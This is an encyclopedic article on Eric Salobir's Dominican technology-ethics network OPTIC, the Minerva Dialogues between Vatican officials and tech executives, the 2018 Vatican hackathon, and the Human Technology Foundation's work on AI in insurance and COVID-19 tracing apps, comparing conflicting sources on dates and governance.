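# OPTIC and the Human Technology Foundation: Eric Salobir's Organisations Between the Catholic Church and the Technology Industry

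## Who Eric Salobir is and how OPTIC began

OPTIC is an international network in which engineers, executives, academics and theologians discuss how new technologies affect people. Eric Salobir, a French Catholic priest, founded it in 2012 within the Dominican Order, to which he belongs. He is also president of the Human Technology Foundation, which studies the ethics of digital technology and advises governments and companies. Much of his work brings technology leaders together with officials of the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church. In March 2018 the Catholic news site Crux described him as an informal Vatican ambassador to Silicon Valley.

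### From banking to religious media

Salobir was born in 1970 to two teachers, neither of them a practising Catholic. In his book *Dieu et la Silicon Valley* ("God and Silicon Valley", 2020), he recalls coming to the faith on his own at nine or ten, by wondering why there is something rather than nothing. He studied at ISC Paris, a business school. He then worked in the trade section of the French embassy in Prague and in investment banking at Crédit Lyonnais in Paris, according to his biography for a United Nations commission, AI for Good's *Commissioner — Father Eric Salobir*.

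He stayed at the bank for three years. In Purpose Nation's podcast interview *Father Eric Salobir, O.P.*, recorded soon after March 2018, he said that he had enjoyed the work and the income, but that what mattered to him was the scout troop he led at weekends and evening prayer groups. Cassini (2018) adds in the Le Monde profile *Frère Eric Salobir, le prêtre qui connecte le pape à la Silicon Valley* that his boss was about to promote him when he announced that he wanted to become a priest. He joined the Dominicans in 2000.

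The Dominicans, formally the Order of Preachers, date from the thirteenth century. Their friars live in communities but travel to preach, and they consider study part of preaching. The order governs itself. Its highest authority is the General Chapter, an assembly that in 2010 elected Bruno Cadoré Master of the Order, its worldwide head, according to the English Dominicans' *General Chapter 2013* (2013).

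Salobir argues mostly from history that such an order should take up technology. Thomas Aquinas worked through the pagan philosophy of Aristotle, and his teacher Albert the Great did the same with natural science. Around 1300, a friar named Alessandro della Spina worked out how to make spectacles, a method their inventor had kept secret, and taught it to everyone. The example closest to OPTIC's work is Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican who reviewed the new science of cybernetics in Le Monde in December 1948. Dubarle foresaw machines that could search the contents of the world's libraries, and he feared machines for governing that would use deliberate injustice to achieve the "statistical happiness of the masses". Salobir knows these examples are selective, since he also recalls that Giordano Bruno, another Dominican, was imprisoned by the Roman Inquisition and burned at the stake.

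Salobir came to the subject through media work. During his first year in the order, a journalist who managed a Christian radio station offered him a small job there, and when she left she made him chief editor. While still a student, he helped start *Retraite dans la ville* ("Retreat in the City"), an online retreat for Lent with a video homily every Sunday. Cassini dates its start to 2002. He later ran the web television that accompanied the Catholic programmes of the public channel France 2.

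By January 2013 he was the Order's General Promoter for social communications. He was responsible for its website and monthly bulletin and was touring Asia to talk to friars about preaching online, according to Dominicans Macau's *The Use of Mass Media for Preaching* (2013). The Master later merged the Order's internet office into Salobir's. Salobir gave up the post in early 2018, when Cadoré appointed a successor.

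He also advised the Holy See. An undated notice on VietCatholic lists him among new consultors, or outside advisers, of the Pontifical Council for Social Communications. It probably dates from before February 2012, because it refers to Timothy Dolan of New York as an archbishop, and he became a cardinal that month. In April 2017 Pope Francis made him a consultor of the Secretariat for Communications, the Vatican's new media department (Vatican Radio, 2017). Both appointments concerned communications, so Cassini's description of him as the Church's official expert in technologies goes further than either title.

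### The founding and the name

Published accounts agree that OPTIC was founded in 2012, though those with dates were written at least six years later. They differ on who founded it. Cassini credits Salobir, while Heilweil (2019), in the Fortune article *Deliver Us From A.I.?*, credits the Dominicans. Salobir writes that the Order "inspired" OPTIC's creation, and the Order uses the phrase "under the aegis" in its announcement of an agreement between OPTIC and the Angelicum (2022), the Dominican university in Rome. The difference matters little, because Salobir was a friar with a communications post in the Order, and a project of his would have been hard to tell apart from one of the Order's.

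The name OPTIC joins O.P., the initials that Dominicans write after their names, to the letters T, I and C. On a poster for an event in June 2015, *Tech to Preach* (2015), the Order expanded these letters as "Technology, Information, and Communication". The I stands for "Informatics" in the International Dominican Foundation's *Order of Preachers for Technology, Informatics & Communication* and for "Innovation" in Salobir's United Nations biography. "Information" is probably the original, because TIC is the ordinary French abbreviation for *technologies de l'information et de la communication*, the equivalent of the English ICT, and the poster is the oldest dated text of the three.

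According to Cassini, Salobir saw how urgent it was to think about the ethics of technology after a long breakfast in Palo Alto with Reid Hoffman, the billionaire co-founder of LinkedIn. Hoffman remarked that creating companies was all very well, but wondered what one ought to bring to society. Writing in July 2018, Cassini places the breakfast "five years ago", in about 2013, but she also writes that Salobir created OPTIC in 2012 to give substance to these reflections. If the breakfast led to OPTIC, at least one of these dates is wrong.

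Salobir's book makes the problem worse. In it he describes going to Northern California in July 2014 for a colloquium at the Dominican school in Berkeley on whether philosophy and theology could still find a common language. The Western Dominican Province (2014) had announced a colloquium on that theme in its spring newsletter, with the philosopher John Searle among the speakers. Salobir found the question fascinating but too far from economics and engineering, so he took the train to Silicon Valley. He presents this trip as the start of his dealings there, though he does not say it was his first visit. If it was, the breakfast happened in 2014 at the earliest, two years after OPTIC's founding.

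Hoffman may still have mattered a great deal. Salobir writes that if he owes the path he has followed since to any one person, it is to Hoffman. That is consistent with the dates if OPTIC already existed when they met and the meeting changed what Salobir did with it.

The surviving evidence from the early years points the same way. The Dominicans in Macau, reporting on Salobir's visit in January 2013, wrote about evangelisation through the internet and did not mention OPTIC or ethics. *On Vatican hackathon* (Herlin, 2018) quotes Salobir as saying that young parishioners who worked at technology companies had thought up a 2014 programming contest in San Francisco "exclusively for the benefit of the Church". For the 2015 sequel, the Order called OPTIC "a branch of the Order of Preachers", and the organisers asked for software that would spread the Gospel. Salobir describes his career in the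 same order in the Purpose Nation interview, with media first, then digital media, then a gradual move to technology when people in the Church and in the industry asked him to bring the two sides together.

OPTIC probably began as a project for religious communication and turned to the ethics of technology around the middle of the decade. The evidence is thin, though. A poster for a coding weekend doesn't cover everything its sponsor does, and Salobir maintains in his book that the Order wanted a network on ethical questions from the start. The older aim also persisted. *OPTIC, preaching at the digital frontier* (2024), by the Dominicans of Canada, still presented the network's work as a form of preaching.

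### What OPTIC set out to do

By the late 2010s Salobir consistently described OPTIC's purpose as putting the human being at the centre of the development of disruptive technologies. He told Heilweil that this means seeing a person not only as a customer or user but also as a father, a wife, a citizen or an employee. OPTIC brought together people from the human sciences, companies, regulators and charities to discuss a single topic and produce a white paper or a conference. In his book he describes OPTIC as halfway between a think tank and an international network of friends.

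OPTIC's method rests on the view that technology is not neutral. In describing OPTIC, the International Dominican Foundation says that most technologies are not good or evil in themselves, but that they come from people's intentions and ideas about human values. Salobir told Purpose Nation that the neutrality of technology was "a dream" from which everybody has now woken. He argued that a hammer has little intention behind it because it is simple. Makers build more purpose into more complex devices, he said, and a great deal into a brain implant or an artificial intelligence (AI) system.

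He illustrated the point with criminal courts. A judge imprisons people for what they have done, whereas software that estimates the risk of an offence sorts people by their resemblance to others, perhaps by ethnic or religious background. A court that relies on it may imprison someone for belonging to a group. Replacing the judge with software therefore changes what justice is, even if everyone involved thinks it only does the same job faster.

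The book is less consistent on this. In its introduction, Salobir calls new technologies tools and servants, neither benevolent nor malevolent, which is close to the position he rejected in the interview. The two statements are compatible only if a "tool" can reflect its maker's intentions, as the foundation's wording allows.

Salobir told Crux that OPTIC aimed to ask the right question, not to supply the right answer, and that it wanted to put to Silicon Valley the "questions nobody asks them". He added that its members were not the decision-makers. But OPTIC has also offered answers. Gènéthique's *Optic Technology, an NGO for the ethical development of technology* credits the network with ethical recommendations on AI, big data and blockchain, made in the hope of "good regulations".

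OPTIC was open about its religious basis. "We don't hide that it's Judeo-Christian," Salobir told Heilweil, while stressing that OPTIC looked for common ground with people of any faith or none. In the podcast he said that the network's membership was non-denominational, but that it took its definition of a human being from Christian anthropology, the Church's account of what a person is. He also thought believers could not settle a dispute over which values to build into a machine by announcing what God wants, because this would not persuade anyone else. They had to offer their tradition without imposing it. An atheist could therefore join the discussion on equal terms, but did not have an equal say in OPTIC's definition of a person.

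Salobir uses that idea mainly to criticise transhumanism, the movement that hopes to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, including death. He told Cassini that technology can draw people into hubris by making them believe it will save them, and he called it "the new golden calf", after the idol that the Israelites worship in the Book of Exodus. In the podcast he looked forward to AI and biotechnology curing diseases and helping disabled people to recover, but he objects to the belief that a human being is nothing more than information. At a panel in which Salobir took part, the physicist Max Tegmark had dismissed the special status of humans as a kind of carbon chauvinism. Salobir answered that consciousness and morality do not reduce to zeros and ones, that something always remains, and that some scientists without any faith think so too. He offered this as an observation,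 without the argument that a convinced reductionist would want.

### The board, and what "independent" meant

By 2018 OPTIC had a scientific committee and a foundation with a board. Cassini reported that Prince Nikolaus of Liechtenstein chaired the foundation, although Herlin had named Salobir as its chair four months earlier. Two other board members, Hoffman and Carlo d'Asaro Biondo, let her publish their names. D'Asaro Biondo, a Catholic, was Google's president of partnerships in Europe and also handled its contacts with the Vatican. OPTIC did not disclose its donors. Salobir later dedicated his book to the prince, Hoffman, d'Asaro Biondo and the McKinsey executive James Manyika, calling them "mentors and accomplices", so at least three of the people who oversaw him were also close allies.

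According to Cassini, the scientific committee included Antoine Petit, president of the French national research centre CNRS; Nozha Boujemaa of the computing institute Inria; Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab; and Cadoré, the Master of the Order. The Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profit groups that included OPTIC, instead lists Ito and Cadoré as board members in its entry *OPTIC Technology Network*. They may have sat on both bodies.

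The same entry describes OPTIC as founded by the Order but "independent", and a few lines later names Cadoré, the head of the Order, as a board member. Salobir writes that OPTIC is independent of the Vatican, and Cadoré's seat does not contradict this, since the Dominicans elect their own Master. Independence from the Order is harder to establish. Cassini's French phrase, *un réseau indépendant des dominicains*, can mean either a network independent of the Dominicans or an independent network that belongs to them. Crux reported that OPTIC had started under the Order and the patronage of the Holy See but now acted on its own, under a diverse group of lay men and women, although Cadoré is a friar and a priest.

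OPTIC had its own board, and most of the board's known members came from outside the Order. Cadoré's one seat would not have let him dictate to the others, but he had authority over Salobir regardless of that seat, because Dominican friars vow obedience to the Master. Until early 2018 Salobir also held an office that the Master fills. By 2024 the Dominicans of Canada were describing OPTIC as "under the direct supervision of the Master of the Order", which is hard to reconcile with its independence in 2018 unless the arrangement had changed in between.

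## Hackathons and closed meetings with the technology industry

Salobir told Crux in March 2018 that he wanted OPTIC to be a "do tank" as well as a think tank. Its practical work was mostly hackathons, short contests in which teams of programmers and designers turn an idea into a prototype. OPTIC also held private meetings for technology executives, and Salobir helped start a separate series of closed meetings in Rome between technology executives and Church officials.

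### The hackathons

"Tech to Preach", on 5 and 6 June 2015, was openly religious. The Order of Preachers advertised it as a Catholic hackathon and, on the poster, defined preaching as moving hearts to the Gospel. Crux also mentions a Paris edition, held before 2018, but gives no date or theme.

The Vatican hackathon, or VHacks, ran from 8 to 11 March 2018. About 120 students had 36 hours to build something at the Hotel Columbus, just outside the Vatican. They came from 62 universities according to Cassini, 60 according to Microsoft (2018), and 57 according to the climate campaign Connect4Climate (2018). Greason and Kuritzkes report in *Harvard Students Bring Hackathon to the Vatican* that 45 per cent of the participants were women and 65 per cent had corporate sponsorship for their travel.

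The aim had changed considerably since the 2015 poster. Each team worked on one of three themes: social inclusion, dialogue between religions, or help for migrants and refugees. Pope Francis cared about all three, but none required a specifically Catholic answer, and the students included Sikhs, Buddhists, Jews and Muslims.

Google, Microsoft and Salesforce were partners in the hackathon. Their staff gave workshops and showed students how to use the companies' products, according to Columbia University's *Not the usual hackathon*. The companies could therefore promote their tools to a selected group of future engineers. Corporate sponsors also sat with Vatican officials on the panel that picked the winners.

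The winning team in each category received $2,000, and each member got a Microsoft mixed-reality headset. A Georgetown University team won the refugee prize for Credit/Ability, which would let refugees build financial credibility and so find housing and services. According to the university, donors put the team in touch with religious organisations that might guarantee refugees' housing finance. Co.unity, a crowdfunded job board for homeless people, won the prize for social inclusion.

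Five students from Calgary won the prize for interreligious dialogue with Duo Collegare, a platform connecting volunteers with organisations. The University of Calgary (2018) reported that the team had expected to work on refugees but changed theme at the last minute. One member, Eric Eidelberg, told Greason and Kuritzkes that religious groups talked too much and did too little. He wanted a synagogue, a church and a mosque to work together to help homeless people or respond to a natural disaster, and so make religion "a non-factor". Aleteia's *Refugees may be the real winners of Vatican hacking competition* (2018) reports that Francis greeted the students during his Sunday address, the day after the award ceremony.

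The teams were then to send presentations to Google, Salesforce and other partners, which would choose some projects for their incubation programmes. Salobir hoped that a few would be ready for a synod of bishops on young people that October. Most reports on these plans appeared within weeks of the event, too early to show whether any project survived.

In a December 2021 interview published in *The Vatican and Artificial Intelligence* (Green, 2022), the Irish bishop Paul Tighe called for practical projects that would use AI for an agreed good. The nearest example he could think of was Salobir's hackathon. He remembered a tool to help people in refugee camps explain their health needs, and said it could have gone on to use AI for diagnosis. His wording suggests that he knew of no such development.

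OPTIC also wanted to support businesses for longer than a weekend. In 2018 Salobir told Crux about a planned incubation programme in France that would help young entrepreneurs align their business models with Catholic social teaching, the Church's doctrine on matters such as work, property and poverty. He hoped to show that a company can be profitable because it is ethical. Heilweil reported that by November 2019 a start-up accelerator OPTIC had been working on was no longer active. This was probably the French programme, though neither article connects the two. OPTIC lost its most direct way of testing Salobir's claim about profit, though the accelerator's end does not refute that claim.

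### OPTIC's private consultations

OPTIC's consultations for technology leaders and experts could last up to three days. They followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who attended. Brian Green, who interviewed Tighe and directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, took part in one in 2019. He told Heilweil that it covered AI ethics and whether the technology will centralise or democratise power.

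Green thought OPTIC was unusual because it wanted both sides to benefit. The Church would get good information, and the technologists would think about their work in new ways. He did not report any conclusions.

This meeting may not have been separate from the Minerva Dialogues, a better-known series in Rome. Green has attended those as well, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Pope Leo XIV and Human Dignity in the Age of AI*. In AI and Faith's *Brian Green / Vatican Conference on AI and the Common Good*, he also mentions a meeting just before a Vatican conference in September 2019, but doesn't say who ran it. The best available evidence is Heilweil's account, which presents the consultation as OPTIC's own.

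### The Minerva Dialogues

The Minerva Dialogues are closed annual meetings that began in 2016 at the Dominican convent beside the church of Santa Maria sopra Minerva. In 1633, a Church tribunal at the convent forced Galileo to renounce his belief that the Sun, not the Earth, was at the centre of the universe. Wachtel (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley Is Turning to the Catholic Church*, an article for The Atlantic, reports that Reid Hoffman found it "a little bit weird" to walk in voluntarily past portraits of inquisitors. Hoffman later recruited other AI executives, telling them that the Catholics there did not try to convert anyone and often just asked questions.

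Accounts differ on who approached whom. According to The Irish Times' *The Irish Priest Behind The Scenes Of The Vatican's Work*, Hoffman and other executives approached Salobir at a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016 and asked how to contact the Vatican. Tighe likewise told Green that the technology side did the inviting at first. But The Atlantic reported that Salobir came to Hoffman's doorstep in California. According to Cassini, the two men met years before 2016, so Salobir could have sought out Hoffman first and Hoffman could have asked for an introduction to Rome later.

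Sources also differ on Salobir's role. Religion News Service's *The Catholic Church wants to have a say on the future* (2024) names him as the founder, while The Atlantic credits him with helping to found the meetings. Tighe described him as a bridge between the industry and the Vatican. Tighe became a co-ordinator between the two sides, mostly, he says, because English is his native language. Since 2022 he has been second in command of the Dicastery for Culture and Education, a department of the Holy See comparable to a ministry. The dicastery organised the 2023 meeting, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Audience with participants in the "Minerva Dialogues" meeting* (2023).

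None of these accounts lists OPTIC as an organiser. Salobir seems to have made the introductions, and the Dominicans provided the first venue, but Holy See officials came to run the series. OPTIC held its own consultations. The 2018 hackathon was a joint project of OPTIC, the Holy See's Secretariat for Communication, and students from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Several guests still came from OPTIC's circle. Christian Today's *The Catholic Church wants to have a say on the future*, a reprint of the Religion News Service article, names Hoffman and Carlo d'Asaro Biondo, who both sat on OPTIC's board, and Salobir's ally James Manyika. It also names the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Maurice Lévy of the advertising group Publicis. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, has attended too. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind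 had private audiences with Francis, separate from these meetings. Cassini says that Salobir arranged some meetings between the pope and Silicon Valley leaders, but does not say which.

The early discussions centred on articles that the Silicon Valley participants chose because people without technical training could follow them. The Vatican side included many academics, who had to explain the ideas they found useful in Thomas Aquinas and medieval philosophy in terms the engineers could understand. Tighe remembers a session on the promise of AI for diagnosis and individual treatment plans. He thought these advances would mostly widen the gap between patients unless health systems became fairer.

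Accounts differ on how soon AI became the main subject. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025, citing unnamed people familiar with the meetings, that the talks began with the promise of digitisation and moved on to political polarisation before focusing on AI. Tighe, who attended the first meeting, recalls that the executives had come to warn the Church about AI and were themselves surprised by how fast it was developing.

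The pope received the participants, who included business leaders from the technology industry, on 27 March 2023. In *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"*, Francis (2023) asked them to make the dignity of every person their main test of a new technology. He was concerned that digital technologies had increased inequality in political and social influence as well as in wealth. He also asked whether existing institutions could hold technology companies accountable for the effects of their products.

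### A right to be judged by humans

Hoffman told The Atlantic about one exchange from the Dialogues. The group was discussing whether people could eventually trust AI to sentence criminals. Hoffman thought that if engineers could solve the technical problems, AI might make a better judge than a human. One of the Catholics in the room interrupted to ask, "Don't we as humans have a right to be judged by humans?" Salobir had already raised the prospect of AI judges in probation cases with Crux in 2018.

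Hoffman was comparing two ways of reaching a verdict and favouring the one with fewer errors, while the Catholic participant was asking who may pass judgement at all. This second argument is based on rights, and philosophers call it deontological. It holds that some ways of treating people are wrong even if they produce better results, so greater accuracy does not answer it. Defendants have a right to be heard even when the judge could have guessed correctly what they would say. If people also have a right to a human judge, even a perfect machine would violate it.

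None of this shows that the right exists, and as Hoffman remembers it, the participant gave no reason with the question. Francis gave some in 2023, when he urged caution about letting algorithms make judgements from data on a person's makeup and past behaviour. He warned that such data can carry society's prejudices, though better data might solve that problem. He also insisted that a person's past should not rule out the chance to change, and that algorithms must not exclude mercy or forgiveness. More accurate prediction would not address that concern, because a judge who shows mercy gives a lighter sentence than the offence would justify.

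Salobir's own objection is that risk software assesses people by their resemblance to others. This is narrower than a right to a human judge, which would also apply to a system that considered only the facts of one person's case.

If human judges make more mistakes than machines, a right to a human judge would mean that some people spend longer in prison so that everyone can have one. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, could count having a human judge as one benefit among others, but a large enough gain in accuracy would then outweigh it. Some defendants might also prefer the machine, and people can usually waive their rights. If nobody could waive this one, it would be a limit on what courts may do rather than a right of the defendant, and it would need a different defence.

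Tighe's position shows that the disagreement is not simply between the Church and the industry. He told Green that he understood why people reject AI decisions on parole or bail, but that even a "semi-good" AI system might do better than the present courts. In the same interview he criticised consequentialism for leaving out whatever it cannot measure. Hoffman leaves open whether the exchange changed his mind.

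### The argument over secrecy

Salobir defends closed meetings mainly because they let people speak freely. He told Heilweil that chief executives face ethical problems all the time, and that they get blame when something goes wrong but no congratulations when it goes well. Tighe found that the two sides criticised each other's positions more frankly as they came to know each other, which partly supports Salobir. But Tighe also said that many of the best conversations took place on the margins of the meetings, where people explored ideas they might not raise with the full group. Some guests evidently held back even from one another, which a rule against quoting them outside the room cannot prevent.

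According to Religion News Service, the Dialogues have no website, and anonymity also suits participants who do not want to link their companies with the Catholic Church. Cassini found the same reluctance among Salobir's contacts. This reluctance makes it less likely that executives attend for the publicity, and The Atlantic notes that neither Schmidt nor Scott has spoken much about the meetings. They may still come to influence the Church, since they could do that without publicity.

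Outsiders cannot check what the closed meetings achieve. The Chatham House Rule only partly explains this, since it would let the organisers publish a summary without names. When Green asked in 2021 whether the Church's conversations on AI had led to action, Tighe was "not sure anything has turned into direct actions". He pointed instead to mutual respect, and to Hoffman and Mitchell Baker of Mozilla speaking at a public Vatican conference in 2019. Green has met the same difficulty at his own university, which helped several companies with ethics around 2018, including some "that we still can't talk about". Some of those companies have had ethical trouble.

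Secrecy also makes the Church harder to defend. AI and Faith's *The Engagements of Silicon Valley with the Vatican* disputes a claim by two Silicon Valley figures that the Vatican does not understand AI. It cites the technical degrees of two priests involved, which anyone can verify. But it also asks how the critics can know what the Church knows when they have never attended the Minerva meetings. Nobody else who has not been invited can know either, including readers sympathetic to the essay's argument.

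The clearest evidence of Catholic influence on an AI company comes from a different channel, Anthropic's consultation on the "constitution" that sets out the values of its AI model, Claude. When Anthropic published a new version in January 2026, it named Tighe, Green and Brendan McGuire, a Silicon Valley priest, among the outside commenters. Religion News Service's *Inside the unlikely Vatican-Anthropic relationship that's reshaping the AI ethics debate* (2026) traces the contact to an email in October 2025 that introduced Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, to the theologian Charles Camosy, who then brought in Green. Tighe and Green had both attended the Minerva Dialogues, so those meetings may have helped lead to their involvement. Outsiders can connect the three men with the constitution only because Anthropic named them.

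## The Human Technology Foundation and its relation to OPTIC

Since 2020 Salobir has appeared in public mainly as president of the Human Technology Foundation, which does the kind of research and advisory work that OPTIC used to do. The Dominicans still run a network called OPTIC, so the foundation cannot simply be OPTIC under a new name.

### When the foundation began

The foundation dates from 2012, the year OPTIC was founded, according to *Human Technology Foundation*, a profile on the website of the Council for Inclusive Capitalism, a business network. Two French listings, makesense's *Human Technology Foundation* and Motherbase's *Human Technology Foundation*, give the same year in almost the same words. All three probably copied the foundation's description of itself, so they count as one piece of evidence. But according to Salobir's United Nations biography, AI for Good's *Father Eric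 Salobir*, he founded OPTIC in 2012 and the Human Technology Foundation, as an "independent" body, in 2016. People usually supply their own biographies, so both dates may come from Salobir or his staff.

The foundation's name appears later than either date. In July 2018 Cassini reported that OPTIC had a foundation with its own board. In November 2019 Heilweil still wrote only of "Optic", and Salobir discussed its forthcoming research under that name. Optic (2020), a February 2020 entry in Santa Clara University's online collection, likewise describes a "Dominican research and action network".

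The earliest dated use of the new name seems to be in Perkins Coie's *Technology Governance in a Time of Crisis* (2020), a notice of 21 July in which the American law firm introduced a report on pandemic technology. The Human Technology Foundation's report, which has the same title, shows that the foundation was already established. It had offices in Paris and Montreal, a general director and a head of research, and Salobir's foreword mentions its "signature method". The English file's name contains "OPTIC PostCovid Report", so someone involved was still using the old name.

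After that, sources do not clearly separate the two organisations. A speaker's biography, Les Rencontres Économiques' *Éric Salobir*, calls him president of the foundation's executive committee and founder of OPTIC, but credits OPTIC with the research reports and the advice to policymakers. The Council for Inclusive Capitalism credits the same work to the foundation. GESDA's *Eric Salobir* calls him president of OPTIC in the heading and president of the foundation in the first sentence. The foundation's profile claims a network of several thousand members, and the International Dominican Foundation claims the same for OPTIC. Their lists of cities both include Paris, Montreal, San Francisco, Rome and Geneva.

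### A change of name or a division

A change of name would explain the shared year, the shared wording and the file name, but not why the Dominicans of Canada were inviting student groups to join OPTIC in November 2024. At that time the network had its own website and email address and answered directly to the Master of the Order. The invitation would make sense if OPTIC and the Foundation were separate bodies founded four years apart. But if a separate research foundation had existed since 2016, it is odd that Salobir was still presenting the research to Fortune as OPTIC's three years later.

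The evidence best fits a division in stages. OPTIC acquired a foundation as its legal body, perhaps in 2016 and certainly by 2018. By mid-2020 the foundation was called the Human Technology Foundation and had taken over the research and the work for governments and companies, while the Dominican network kept the name OPTIC. This would partly explain the two founding dates, with 2012 as the start of the work and 2016 as the start of the legal body.

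A division would also explain why OPTIC looked independent of the Order in 2018 but not in 2024. AI for Good now calls the foundation "independent". Perhaps the independent part of OPTIC became the foundation, and the Order kept the rest.

OPTIC and the Human Technology Foundation are almost certainly two separate bodies today, and the foundation very likely grew out of OPTIC. The timing is much less certain, because the 2016 date comes from a single biography and the link between the foundation Cassini described and today's legal entity is an inference.

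The foundation's legal form is also unclear. Motherbase lists it under number 839153350 in SIREN, the French system for identifying organisations. This suggests that it is registered in France, but the number could belong to a foundation under French law, an endowment fund or an association. makesense calls it a foundation, but its standard note on such organisations would also fit an association or a cooperative. The statutes or the official register entry would settle the question. Both listings give its address as 222 Rue du Faubourg Saint-Honoré in Paris, which is also the address of a Dominican priory.

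### OPTIC Labs and the Montreal evening

OPTIC's most visible activity is now for students. An "OPTIC Lab" is a place, such as a university chaplaincy, where students and young professionals discuss the ethics of technology and its effects on society. The network gives group leaders a kit of suggested videos with questions for each, and it helps students lead the debates themselves. The project is called Bright Mirror, after *Black Mirror*, the Netflix series about realistic but grim technological futures.

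The Order of Preachers' *The OPTIC network offers a kit of activities to raise awareness* describes one such evening at the Dominican student centre in Montreal. Clément Augustin and Marc de Preaumont, students at the business school HEC Montréal, led a discussion on whether people should entrust their love lives to algorithms. Most of the students used dating apps. They asked whether the apps make it easier to meet someone or trap people in an endless search for a person who meets countless criteria. They also asked whether the algorithms help users find the right partner or keep them as customers for as long as possible.

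That last question raises a real conflict of interest. When two subscribers meet through an app and stay together, the company loses two customers, so it may earn more from matches that nearly work. Companies don't necessarily design their apps to fail, though, because an app that never produced a couple would soon lose its reputation. Students can work through both sides without technical training. The question also illustrates Salobir's argument that makers build their purposes into their devices. The Order of Preachers reports the students' questions but not their conclusions or the number of Labs.

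The Order hopes that this work will help build a society aligned with the Gospel. The Human Technology Foundation instead describes its aims as human rights and the well-being of populations, and the contributors to its pandemic report wanted a practical ethics "without advocating any particular moral code". This difference may reflect the two bodies' audiences rather than their beliefs. OPTIC addresses chaplaincies and Dominican friars, while the foundation addresses ministries and companies, many of which could not adopt a religious argument even if they agreed with its conclusion.

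### The foundation's programme

The foundation does research in practical ethics and supports politicians and other decision-makers, as well as large companies and entrepreneurs. Its research projects bring together several countries and disciplines, and it tries to connect universities with business and the rest of society.

Salobir does some of the advising himself. He has been a member of the Conseil national du numérique, which advises the French government on digital questions, and he sits on the AI for Good Global Commission as the foundation's president. He set out the religious reasoning behind his work in a 2020 book published under his own name.

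### Insurance and shared risk

In November 2019 Salobir told Heilweil that OPTIC would publish a report later that year on the risks of AI in insurance. Academics, regulators, technology companies and insurers in Europe and Canada were working on it together. Salobir was concerned that AI would make it easier to predict who is likely to become ill and to charge those people more. "If you're fortunate, good for you. If not, too bad," he said. He thought this was bad for solidarity. Heilweil wrote before the report was published and gives no findings.

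Suppose 1,000 people want a year's cover against an illness that costs €10,000 to treat. Nine hundred of them have a 1 per cent chance of falling ill, and the other hundred have an 11 per cent chance. The insurer can expect 9 cases in the larger group and 11 in the smaller one, so it will pay out about €200,000. If it cannot tell the groups apart, it has to charge everyone €200, leaving aside its costs and profit.

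Now suppose that software can tell the two groups apart. A premium that matches each person's risk is €100 in the larger group and €1,100 in the smaller. The same number of people fall ill and the total cost is the same, but €90,000 of the bill has moved from the nine hundred to the hundred. This can happen even if no insurer wants it. Once one company offers the healthier customers a price of €100, they will leave any company that charges €200, and that company will keep only the customers who cost it €1,100 each. If prediction became perfect, insurance would disappear, because the 20 people who were going to fall ill would each face a premium of €10,000 and nobody else would need cover.

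The nine hundred could reply that they had been paying twice what their own risk justified. Where people can reduce their risk, for example by giving up smoking, a price that reflects it may also encourage them to do so. Salobir's word "fortunate" suggests that his objection is strongest for inherited conditions and other bad luck. Before people know which group they belong to, they all have a reason to prefer the common premium, since it also protects them if they turn out to be in the smaller group, and prediction removes that protection.

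A law could forbid insurers to use such predictions. But if customers can get the predictions themselves, the healthier ones could decide that €200 is a bad bargain and drop out. Keeping the common price might then require compulsory cover. Doctors could still use better predictions to offer the hundred people earlier treatment.

### The pandemic report

The foundation's 2020 report was about how governments and employers should choose and control digital tools against COVID-19. It dealt mostly with contact-tracing apps, which warn people who have been near someone infected. In his foreword, Salobir thanks about thirty experts, while the technology lawyers' association ITechLaw counts 45 writers from 13 countries. More than twenty ITechLaw members contributed, as did staff from Samsung and the accounting firm EY.

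Part of the report discusses the comparisons people use to understand an epidemic. If they think of it as a war, they expect the state to defend them against an outside enemy, although anyone may be carrying the virus. If they think of mass surveillance, they are likely to reject every tracing tool. The contributors preferred to start from care, because each person can both catch the virus from others and infect them.

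They then proposed a procedure. An organisation first sets up a group that represents everyone with a stake in the tool and includes technical, legal and ethical experts. The group works out what people need before it considers any technology. Once it has a candidate, it fills in a matrix with columns for the tool's features, the risks they raise and possible ways to reduce those risks. The matrix has seven parts:

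- ethical purpose and benefit to society
- accountability
- transparency and explainability
- fairness and non-discrimination
- safety and reliability
- open data, fair competition and intellectual property
- privacy

The group goes back to the matrix each time the project changes. It can also fill in a matrix for each of several tools and compare their risks.

ITechLaw members and foundation staff tried the matrix on eleven systems. They praised COVI, an app planned by the Montreal AI institute Mila, for its layered explanations and for quizzes that would test whether a sample of users understood them. India's Aarogya Setu did worse at first. The government had kept the code closed, so independent researchers could not settle a dispute between the app's developers and hackers who reported security flaws. Under public pressure, the government released the code of the Android app and offered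 rewards for finding bugs. The reviewers doubted the benefit of Britain's app, partly because the authorities had decided to start manual tracing before the app was finished.

The contributors also cited an Oxford estimate that about 60 per cent of a population would have to use a tracing app for it to work nationally. They put smartphone ownership at 80 per cent in France and 30 per cent in India. By those figures, an app would have fallen short in India even if every smartphone owner had installed it. Mila thought COVI's AI features would need only about 10 per cent uptake.

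These reviews are limited because the reviewers worked mainly from public documents and some of the systems were unfinished. The reviewers praised COVI for what Mila intended to do.

The report's recommendations include an independent control body, outside audits of the code and published impact studies. The contributors also wanted laws against discrimination and advised organisations to define what counts as a crisis, so that emergency tools do not become permanent. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Technology Governance in a Time of Crisis* (2020), a summary by a Canadian law firm whose lawyers contributed, the debate should not be only about privacy, and necessity should be the guiding principle. Necessity was difficult to show for the tracing apps because, as the contributors acknowledged, very few studies had tested whether digital tracing worked.

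### Investment and jobs

The foundation has since worked on tools and projects for business. The venture capital firm Partech reports in its *2024 Sustainability Report* that it helped the foundation develop an open-source framework called "Responsible Investment in Tech". Investors can use the framework to screen a company before investing, by assessing its good and bad effects on the planet and on people, starting with the end users.

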